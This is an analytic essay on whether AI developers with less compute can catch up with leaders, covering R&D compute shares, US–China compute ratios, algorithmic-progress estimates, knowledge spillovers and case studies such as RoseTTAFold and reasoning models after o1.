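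The shares measure dollars spent. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside suppliers but excludes the hardware it owns, which makes its share look somewhat too high.

These shares indicate how much a follower could save by copying. If OpenAI spends 90% of its R&D compute on finding out what works, a follower who already knew everything OpenAI had learned could repeat the result with about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Real followers know only part of what the leader has learned, but they should still need fewer experiments and so put a larger share of their compute into final runs.

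MiniMax fits this prediction, and it also had help from training on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, which erases the difference from Z.ai. That figure is too low, though, because the total still includes the money MiniMax spent developing those models. A company can also have a high share because it skips experiments it can't afford.

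So data from three companies is weak evidence on whether followers save on experiments. It is clearer that any savings were limited, because both followers still used more than three quarters of their R&D compute for work other than final runs.

If DeepSeek's final runs also took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the total, the R&D compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. But 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each cost nearly $900 million a year. These estimates are so far apart that anyone quoting a compute gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI should say which one they used.

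### Gaps between companies

The best recent figures for the leaders are Epoch AI's estimates of the computing capacity each company was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users combined. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
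| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable of the larger estimates, because OpenAI has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to guess what share of the parent company's chips goes to the AI laboratory rather than to other uses, such as choosing advertisements.

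A developer's spending over the year before it releases a model is a better guide to the compute that went into the model than its capacity at the end of the calendar year. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic ended 2025 with about two thirds of OpenAI's capacity, but its cloud bill for the year was only just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added many of its chips late in the year, and chips that arrived in December can't have contributed to a model released in the summer.

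Epoch's table includes no Chinese developers, so comparisons with them have to rely on spending. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. On R&D compute alone, OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion in 2025, which is 57 times MiniMax's disclosed figure and 37 times Z.ai's, though those two figures cover periods that began in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies. Alibaba and ByteDance are far richer, and the gap between them and OpenAI may well be much smaller.

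The gap can be narrower between the final training runs of single models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Its guess for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, is ten times higher, at $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, though it calls this guess speculative. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier GPT-4o and added little compute in post-training.

These ratios go out of date quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that. A follower would have had to roughly quadruple its own compute every year to keep its ratio to OpenAI from widening. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

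### Serving users as a rival claim on chips

A chip that is answering a customer's question can't run an experiment at the same time. If the leader puts a share $r_L$ of its compute into R&D and the follower a share $r_F$, then

$$\text{gap in R\&D compute} = \text{gap in total compute} \times \frac{r_L}{r_F}$$

Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) described this problem at a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that American compute may be 10 to 100 times China's, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research for the next generation of models, whereas at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". If Alibaba had a tenth of a leader's total compute and could spare a fifth of it for R&D, while the leader used half of its own for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, the leader would have 25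 times as much R&D compute as Alibaba.

The fifth is invented, and Lin's remark is hard to turn into a number. In the English version that Business Today (2026) printed from a Bloomberg report, delivery takes up "most of our resources", which is weaker than "the vast majority". It is also unclear what he meant by delivery. He contrasted it with next-generation research, so it could include training models that Alibaba had promised to customers as well as running them. In his keynote at the same summit, he described building a model of 3 to 4 billion parameters because phone manufacturers had asked for one. Training a model like that counts as R&D compute, even if it does nothing to advance the frontier.

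According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, and executives at the summit named limited computing capacity as a key hurdle.

However, serving users also brings in revenue that helps pay for the next round of chips. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes career advice and research on AI risk, estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A follower that publishes its model's parameters can leave much of the serving to other companies and their chips, but it also gives up most of the income. The burden of serving is therefore probably heaviest for a company like Alibaba, which sells its models through a large cloud business.

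A leader could not move all its serving compute into research. Customers also reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the developer may have no control over those chips. Epoch counts them for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not for OpenAI, which did not pay for them until 2026. Including the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models might add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

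### Gaps between the United States and China

Estimates of the national gap range from 4 to 100, mostly because they compare different things.

Some estimates count chips by country. In May 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of the large groups of connected chips in each country. Its newer database of chip imports, listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production records to estimate where new chips went. *Chart of the Week*, from a Banyan Hill investment newsletter, gives the results up to June 2026.

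Other estimates are based on spending. *Why America Wins*, by AI Futures Project, draws on public reports of what companies spent on AI chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of capital spending by five American and four Chinese technology companies.

| What the estimate compares | Period | United States ÷ China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on AI chips | 2025 | about 4 | AI Futures Project |
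| Performance of chip clusters located in each country | May 2025 | 5 | Epoch AI |
| New computing power arriving in each country | 2022 to June 2026 | over 7 | Banyan Hill |
| Technology companies' capital spending | 2026 (forecast) | 7.5 | Heffernan |
| Training compute | 2026 | about 16 | Institute for Progress, in Heffernan |
| Production of AI computing power | 2026 | about 50 | 80,000 Hours |
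| Lin's estimate of overall compute | January 2026 | 10 to 100 | ChinaTalk |

The figure of 16 is the one most likely to mislead. An 80,000 Hours podcast episode uses it for the whole of "China's AI computing power", but it is probably a ratio of training compute, not of all the chips in each country. It seems to come from an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to Heffernan's summary, the institute estimated that a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute would put China about 13 months behind, and that distillation makes up for about half of that gap. The podcast gives the same 13 months and compares distillation to having four times as many chips, which is half of a 16-fold gap on a logarithmic scale ($\sqrt{16} = 4$). Heffernan doesn't specify whether the training compute covers only final runs or all R&D.

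For total compute, the import figure of just over 7 is the best supported because it is based on customs and production records. The import data also show the gap growing, with the United States receiving 72% of the world's new AI computing power in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Spending is a worse guide because AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. A fourfold gap in chip spending therefore means a larger gap in computing power.

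Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, so counts by location or ownership miss some of the compute they can use. 80,000 Hours calls renting the biggest channel through which they get American chips. Including rented chips would shrink the gap, but we can't determine by how much from these figures.

A national ratio is also a poor guide to any one developer's compute, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15% of what was in operation. On those figures, a single developer with all the compute Chinese companies owned would still have had only a third to a half as much as OpenAI.

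### The shift towards post-training

Leaders are also changing what they spend compute on. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* presents almost the same numbers as fact, saying that American firms "now" spend over half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. This is probably the same projection rather than a second piece of evidence.

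The 67% must include pretraining experiments, because final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Pretraining compute can also grow while its share falls. If the percentages held for OpenAI alone, its pretraining compute would have risen from about 69,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 (67% of its capacity) to about 122,000 at the end of 2025 (7%).

OpenAI is the clearest case of the shift to post-training. It built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Anthropic, xAI and especially Google relied less on post-training, as they also made significant gains from larger pretraining runs.

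The shift makes the $6ND$ rule less useful for adding up compute, because the rule counts only pretraining. This omission hardly mattered for DeepSeek-V3, where post-training took 0.2% of the chip-hours. But if reinforcement learning made up half of a model's training compute, the rule would miss that half.

Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation, because the model has to generate its attempts, and chips run at lower utilisation during generation than during training. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At the middle of each range, a FLOP costs about twice as much as in pretraining under the main text's assumption and seven times as much under the appendix's. A gap measured in FLOP will therefore understate the gap in money whenever the leader does more reinforcement learning than the follower.

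## Estimating how fast a known capability becomes cheaper to reach

How soon a follower with less compute can match the leader's model depends on the catch-up rate. To put that rate into a formula, let $C_q(t)$ be the smallest amount of training compute with which any developer has reached capability level $q$ by date $t$, in years. Between two dates, the rate is

$$g = \left(\frac{C_q(t_0)}{C_q(t_1)}\right)^{1/(t_1-t_0)}$$

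If the first model to reach a level took $10^{25}$ FLOP, and another reached it with $10^{24}$ FLOP eighteen months later, then $g = 10^{1/1.5} \approx 4.6$. The compute needed halves about every seven and a half months when $g = 3$, and every three months when $g = 16$.

Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60. Nearly all count only the final training run, and mostly only its pretraining, because developers publish little about the rest.

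### The leader's own gain

Leaders also get more out of each FLOP every year, but their gain is harder to measure. For a capability first reached a year ago, we can compare the original training run with a newer one that matches it. We can't do this at the frontier, because nobody has used last year's methods to reach this year's best level. Researchers instead train a series of small models with the old methods and extrapolate from them to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed.

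The catch-up rate may well be the higher of the two because followers, unlike the leader, know the goal is reachable and can use existing models to write training text or act as teachers in distillation. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's 2026 review of these estimates, Anson Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an old capability but doesn't let anyone reach a higher one with the same compute. A high catch-up rate is therefore poor evidence that the leader's methods are improving just as fast.

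### Where the main estimates come from

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier paper by Ho and others, gives the oldest estimate still in wide use: the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 3-fold a year. They fitted a statistical model to 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring performance by a model's error in predicting text. They counted only pretraining, so their figure leaves out gains from post-training. The transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) accounted for about a 7-fold gain, equal to nearly two years of progress.

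Some developers have better methods than others, but the fit assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good ones. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. According to Epoch AI's review, Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho calls this a potentially devastating objection to his own paper.

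Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a score that combines 38 benchmarks, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that capability $q$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute $C$:

$$q = k \ln C + b$$

Here $k$ is how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. If two models a year apart are equally capable, then $k \ln C_0 + b_0 = k \ln C_1 + b_1$, and so

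$$g = \frac{C_0}{C_1} = e^{(b_1 - b_0)/k}$$

Estimating $k$ requires models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. Three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and the average $k$ was 0.168. With that value, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives $g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$.

Because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated rate. The Llama 2 family on its own has a $k$ of 0.20 and gives a rate of 4, while the Llama 3.1 family has a $k$ of 0.12 and gives a rate of 20. Uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1 and 50.

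The estimate changes with the method of analysis. When Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from all models with known compute, the rate dropped to 2.7. That is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave 20. They also tried the most direct method, which is to track how the lowest compute among models in a narrow band of capability falls over time. The median across ten bands was about 10, but individual bands ranged from 2 to 400.

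Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used that direct method for his December 2025 estimate. For each of a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis index, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Epoch AI's review gives his overall guess as 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

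| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Models compared | Distilled models | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Error in predicting text | 230 models, 2012 to 2023 | Not treated separately; pretraining only | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Combined benchmark score | The most capable models, with $k$ from three Llama families | Left out | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
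| Ho and colleagues, wider data | Combined benchmark score | The same, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as a fourth family | Included | 5-fold |
| Scher | Score on the Artificial Analysis index | The models with the lowest compute at each level, 2023 to 2025 | Included | 16-fold to nearly 60-fold |

The estimates measure different things, which explains part of the spread. Ho and colleagues' main method tracks the most capable models at each date, so its result is closer to the leader's own gain than to the catch-up rate. When they instead tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, the rate rose from 6 to 9. Scher's estimate best fits the definition of the catch-up rate but is also the most sensitive to a few odd models.

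In his review, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability, including post-training, falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He finds even 10-fold hard to reconcile with how the models' designs changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the methods would have become about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Comparing two OpenAI models gives a lower rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

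### Errors that inflate the rate

Critics raised several objections soon after Scher published his estimate. Most of them apply to any trend line fitted to a few record-setting models.

One objection is that the line may start from a wasteful model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it with about an eleventh of the chip-hours. V3 came out five months later, so the formula gives a catch-up rate of over 300. It is far more likely that Meta had used a lot of compute on a fairly inefficient design. A critic suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 accounted for Scher's result. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 but his weighted average dropped from nearly 60 to 44, so the objection weakens only the higher figure.

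Short intervals distort the estimated yearly rate even more. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, in a year.

Relying on the single model with the least training compute at each capability level is also risky because outsiders have to estimate most models' compute, and some of their estimates are far too low. Keeping only the lowest value at each level tends to select those mistakes. Errors in the database for a couple of models pushed an early version of Scher's result to about 200.

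Benchmarks can also overstate the capability of newer models, because their developers have had time to train towards the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the first kind, on a scale where the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year, and the difference was not statistically significant. With their value of $k$, however, 0.12 points correspond to a factor of $e^{0.12/0.168} \approx 2$ in compute. If only the newer of two models a year apart had such an advantage, the catch-up rate would look twice as high as it was. An estimate based on one popular benchmark could be off by more.

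A distilled model's training compute excludes the compute used to train its teacher, so it shows how much a follower needs if it has access to a teacher. A follower working alone would need more. Scher included distilled models because followers do learn from existing models. That is reasonable for the catch-up claim, which allows distillation. Excluding them would also be difficult, since developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. But Scher's rate already includes the compute saved by distillation, so anyone who uses it can't add that saving separately.

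Scher and his main critic were closer than their argument suggested. Each forecast how little compute it would take by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 that had used $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher forecast 20 times less and the critic about 13 times less, although the critic thought that even a correct forecast of this kind would overstate the true catch-up rate.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

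All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same factor of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 3-fold yearly rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the researchers tried to reproduce that total by combining the gains from individual improvements.

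The researchers began with a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer itself, made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

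Next they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from 7.9-fold at a lenient target for prediction error to 29-fold at a stricter one. They extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, and the benefit of both changes depends on scale. For a run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain might be 20-fold. Over eleven years, these gains average about 2.1-fold a year for the large run and 1.3-fold for the small one.

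These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the LSTM runs stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so there is no data for the last five orders of magnitude of the curves.

Sanderson and colleagues ran a similar test on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Before testing, they sorted methods into those they expected to help at any size and those they expected to help only in large runs. A gain below 1 means that a method made training less compute-efficient.

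| Methods | Expected to help | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | At any size | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | In large runs | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | In large runs | 0.52 | 0.96 |

This only partly supports Sanderson and colleagues' sorting, though they read it as support. The two attention methods went from harmful to roughly neutral, which is consistent with their helping at larger sizes but doesn't show that they do. The methods that should help at any size lost about half of their benefit when the model doubled in size. The two studies also disagree about the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek uses. Sanderson and colleagues put its gain at a factor of 7 to 11 and count it as dependent on scale, while Gundlach and colleagues use a constant factor of 2.

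A small follower can gain less from a new method than a leader does, because some methods save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI's review gives the transformer's advantage over the LSTM as 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$, which means it grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method behaved the same way, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still save compute, but less than an average rate suggests.

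The penalty is worst for universities and start-ups. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used over 200 times as much compute as the typical 2023 model to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves, so a follower of DeepSeek's size can use most methods that need scale. Finding such methods is harder, because they may look useless in small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) concludes from Josephson's work with Sanderson that access to a lot of compute brings a significant research advantage. A follower avoids much of the difficulty of finding methods if it copies one that others have already tested at scale.

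Another reason to be careful with historical rates is that they depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues explain that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against an LSTM, but only shows a constant factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Every serious follower already trains transformers, so it can't get the gain over the LSTM a second time.

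Better data may favour small developers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained public model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same years, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. They suspect that careful data selection matters more for small models, because large ones have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text, but they haven't tested this in large runs. Their yearly rate is about half the old 3-fold estimate, partly because small runs miss the gains that need scale and partly because they left out synthetic data.

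### Pricing a capability a year later

Suppose a leader reaches a new capability with a final run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million for $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP gives a price per operation, at which the leader's run would cost about $170 million. A year later, the cheapest run that reaches the same level would cost:

| Catch-up rate | Training compute | Cost at the same chip price | Cost if chips are also 1.4 times better value |
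|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $57 million | $40 million |
| 6 | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | $28 million | $20 million |
| 16 | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $11 million | $7.5 million |

A follower whose final run is limited to $10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the leader's, catches up within the year only at the highest of these rates, Ho's best guess of 10. That is exactly the rate the follower needs, but Ho's interval runs from 2 to 50. So we can't tell from the published rates whether the catch-up claim holds for a tenfold gap.

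The prices also cover only the final run. If final runs took the same share of R&D spending as they did at MiniMax and Z.ai, a developer making the $28 million run would spend $125 million to $230 million on R&D in total.

Hardware is a separate factor in the last column because the catch-up rate measures operations, not money. The two gains multiply, as in the ImageNet example of Pilz and colleagues. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years. Moore's law (a doubling about every two years) would have given an 11-fold hardware gain over the same period.

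The last column is based on doubling every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. A follower under export controls may not get all of that improvement. If the controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, as AI Futures Project tentatively estimates, they offset about 16 months of hardware progress at that pace. The controls don't directly change the number of operations a given method needs.

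### Moving the cost from training to use

Reasoning models complicate these estimates because they work through a problem at length before answering, which lets a developer reach a given score with less training and more compute per question. Ho's review estimates that early reasoning models improved training efficiency roughly 10-fold on tests such as GPQA (hard science questions) and MATH. A rate based on training compute includes that gain but leaves out the extra compute needed for each answer. That extra compute can grow quickly, since each equal gain in score typically requires multiplying the number of tokens the model uses by a constant factor.

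Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how often people use the model. Suppose model A takes $C_A$ to train and $u_A$ per task, while model B takes less to train, $C_B$, but more per task, $u_B$. Model B saves compute overall until the number of tasks reaches

$$n = \frac{C_A - C_B}{u_B - u_A}$$

Suppose two hypothetical models each have 100 billion active parameters and need about $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per output token. Model A took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train and uses 1,000 tokens per task. Model B took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train and uses 10,000 tokens per task. Model B's extra inference compute cancels out its training saving after 50 billion tasks. Someone who needs the capability for a few thousand difficult tasks will stay far below that number, but a service that handles a billion tasks a day will reach it in 50 days.

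Price data have to take the number of tokens into account as well:

$$\text{price per task} = \text{tokens per task} \times \text{price per token}$$

OpenAI estimates that the price per token for a given level of intelligence has fallen about 40-fold a year. The price per task has fallen more slowly. *Price of Progress* (Gundlach and others, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models, after accounting for the number of tokens each model used. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. For open-weight models alone, the remaining drop was about 3-fold a year after dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

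That 3 does not confirm the 3-fold estimate for training, because the two measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point and attributes the fall in the cost of use mostly to distillation. A smaller model that copies a larger one is cheaper to run, however much it cost to develop both.

Longer reasoning moves some of a follower's computing to the chips that serve users, so it doesn't remove the follower's shortage of compute. In Du Zheng's comparison, one DeepSeek model needed 23 times as many tokens as its OpenAI rival, so its answers would be cheaper only if its price per token were less than a 23rd of OpenAI's. If the two models run on the same kind of chip and need about the same compute per token, each DeepSeek answer also takes about 23 times as much chip time.

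## What followers learn from a leader's published and visible results

Most published catch-up rates count only the final training run, which took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Much of the rest went into finding out what works. A follower who learns this from the leader can skip some of that work. Economists call it a *knowledge spillover* when one firm's research benefits another firm that didn't pay for it.

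How much could a follower save? Let $x$ be the share of the leader's R&D compute that went into final runs, and $f$ the fraction of the remaining work that the follower avoids. If the follower's final runs are as large as the leader's, it needs a share

$$R = x + (1-x)(1-f)$$

of the leader's R&D compute. With OpenAI's $x$ of 9.6%, this gives:

| Other work avoided | R&D compute needed | Saving |
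|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 19% | 5.4-fold |
| 99.6% | 10% | 10-fold |

Spillovers alone could therefore make up for a tenfold compute gap only if the follower skipped practically every experiment. Spillovers don't have to close the whole gap, because better methods also shrink the final training run. But skipping half of the experiments reduces the follower's total compute by less than a factor of two.

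### Where the knowledge comes from

| Channel | What the follower learns | What it spends less on |
|---|---|---|
| A visible success | The goal is reachable | Exploring directions that don't work |
| Papers | How a method works | Experiments on design and data, and the final run or serving users if the method is more efficient |
| Open weights | A complete trained model | Pretraining, if the follower builds on that model |
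| Rumour | What a rival is betting on | Exploratory experiments |
| Staff who move | Unwritten know-how, including what failed | Failed runs and debugging |
| A model's behaviour | Clues to its size and training | Experiments on design |

Published methods can also make it cheaper to serve users. DeepSeek's V2 paper, for example, describes Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. Only open weights can spare a follower most of a final training run, but leaders seldom publish the weights of their best models, so this mostly helps followers catch up with each other. Followers can also get quite specific clues from a model's behaviour. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they derive from.

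A visible success can save followers a lot of compute even if the leader explains nothing. Suppose ten directions look equally promising and only one works. A leader who tries them in random order until one works will test 5.5 on average, while a follower who can tell from the leader's product which direction worked needs to test only that one.

A leader's visible results can also change what a company works on. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, cites an unnamed source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek was also considering nuclear fusion and air taxis at the time. The newsletter adds that a company with few chips risks less by letting someone else try a new approach first.

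People in the industry often compare the effect of a leader's visible results to the four-minute mile. In May 1954, Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy did it about six weeks later. In the popular version, Bannister showed the others that it was possible. But perhaps several runners were about to do it anyway, since Gunder Hägg had run 4:01.4 in 1945 and Landy had been chasing the record for some time.

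Leading AI developers draw on similar ideas, compete fiercely and have roughly similar access to money and chips, so they may reach the same result at about the same time without learning much from each other. If so, the short gaps between their results are poor evidence of how quickly a developer with a tenth of their compute could follow.

### RoseTTAFold after AlphaFold 2

One of the best-documented cases comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin, but DeepMind gave only an outline of its method at the conference that December.

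*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five ideas taken from that outline. One was to give the network the sequences of related proteins directly, instead of statistics computed from them. Another was to train the whole network at once, from the input sequence to the final coordinates. The outline didn't explain how to fit the parts together, so the team experimented with many ways of passing information between them. The team then added a third track of its own, which processes 3D coordinates alongside the sequence and the distances between parts of the protein.

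The result, RoseTTAFold, entered a continuous blind test on 15 May 2021, about five and a half months after the conference, and beat every other server in the test over the next five weeks. The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July, the same day that *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) made DeepMind's full method public.

RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. It scored 80.3% on average, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match with the protein's true shape. Epoch AI read these scores off a chart in the paper. Missing know-how is one possible reason for the difference. Baek and colleagues also mention that their hardware limited the size of their models, and that DeepMind used far more inference compute. DeepMind reported running several chips for days on a single prediction, while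 RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one graphics card after an hour and a half of database searches.

Did the team also train with less compute? Epoch AI estimates $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for RoseTTAFold and $3 \times 10^{21}$ for AlphaFold 2. The first figure comes from 64 Nvidia V100 chips running for four weeks at 30% utilisation, or about 155 million chip-seconds. It implies a peak of about 30 trillion operations per second, which is roughly the V100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic without its specialised matrix units. With those units the peak is 125 trillion, and the estimate becomes

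$$1.55 \times 10^{8} \times 0.3 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

In 32-bit arithmetic it would be about $0.7 \times 10^{21}$, so RoseTTAFold may have used between a quarter of and twice AlphaFold 2's training compute.

The case is good evidence that a skilled follower starting from an outline can get most of the way to a known result within about half a year, but weak evidence that a follower can do so with much less compute.

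### Reasoning models after o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and that scores rose both with more of this training and when the model reasoned for longer. It did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Followers therefore learned which approach to try and that it raised scores, but not the details of how to do it.

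Several followed quickly:

| Developer | Reasoning model | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite, a preview | November 2024 |
| Alibaba | QwQ, a preview | November 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | R1, with open weights | January 2025 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |

DeepSeek's preview came only ten weeks after o1-preview. Release dates may overstate how long the idea took to copy. Epoch AI reports, as hearsay, that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, though Anthropic did not release one publicly until more than five months after the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would mean the followers were further behind than the dates suggest.

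Compute figures exist only for R1 and o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's compute ($4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP against a speculative $4 \times 10^{25}$), but the ratio is a poor measure of what DeepSeek learned from o1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose pretraining took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than 80% of R1's total. The o1 estimate is likewise almost entirely GPT-4o's compute, so the tenfold gap is mostly between V3 and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek didn't need to see o1 to pretrain V3 efficiently.

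o1 could have saved DeepSeek experiments, but there is no public figure for how many. DeepSeek also had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. This fits the view that the runners who followed the first four-minute mile were already close to running one themselves.

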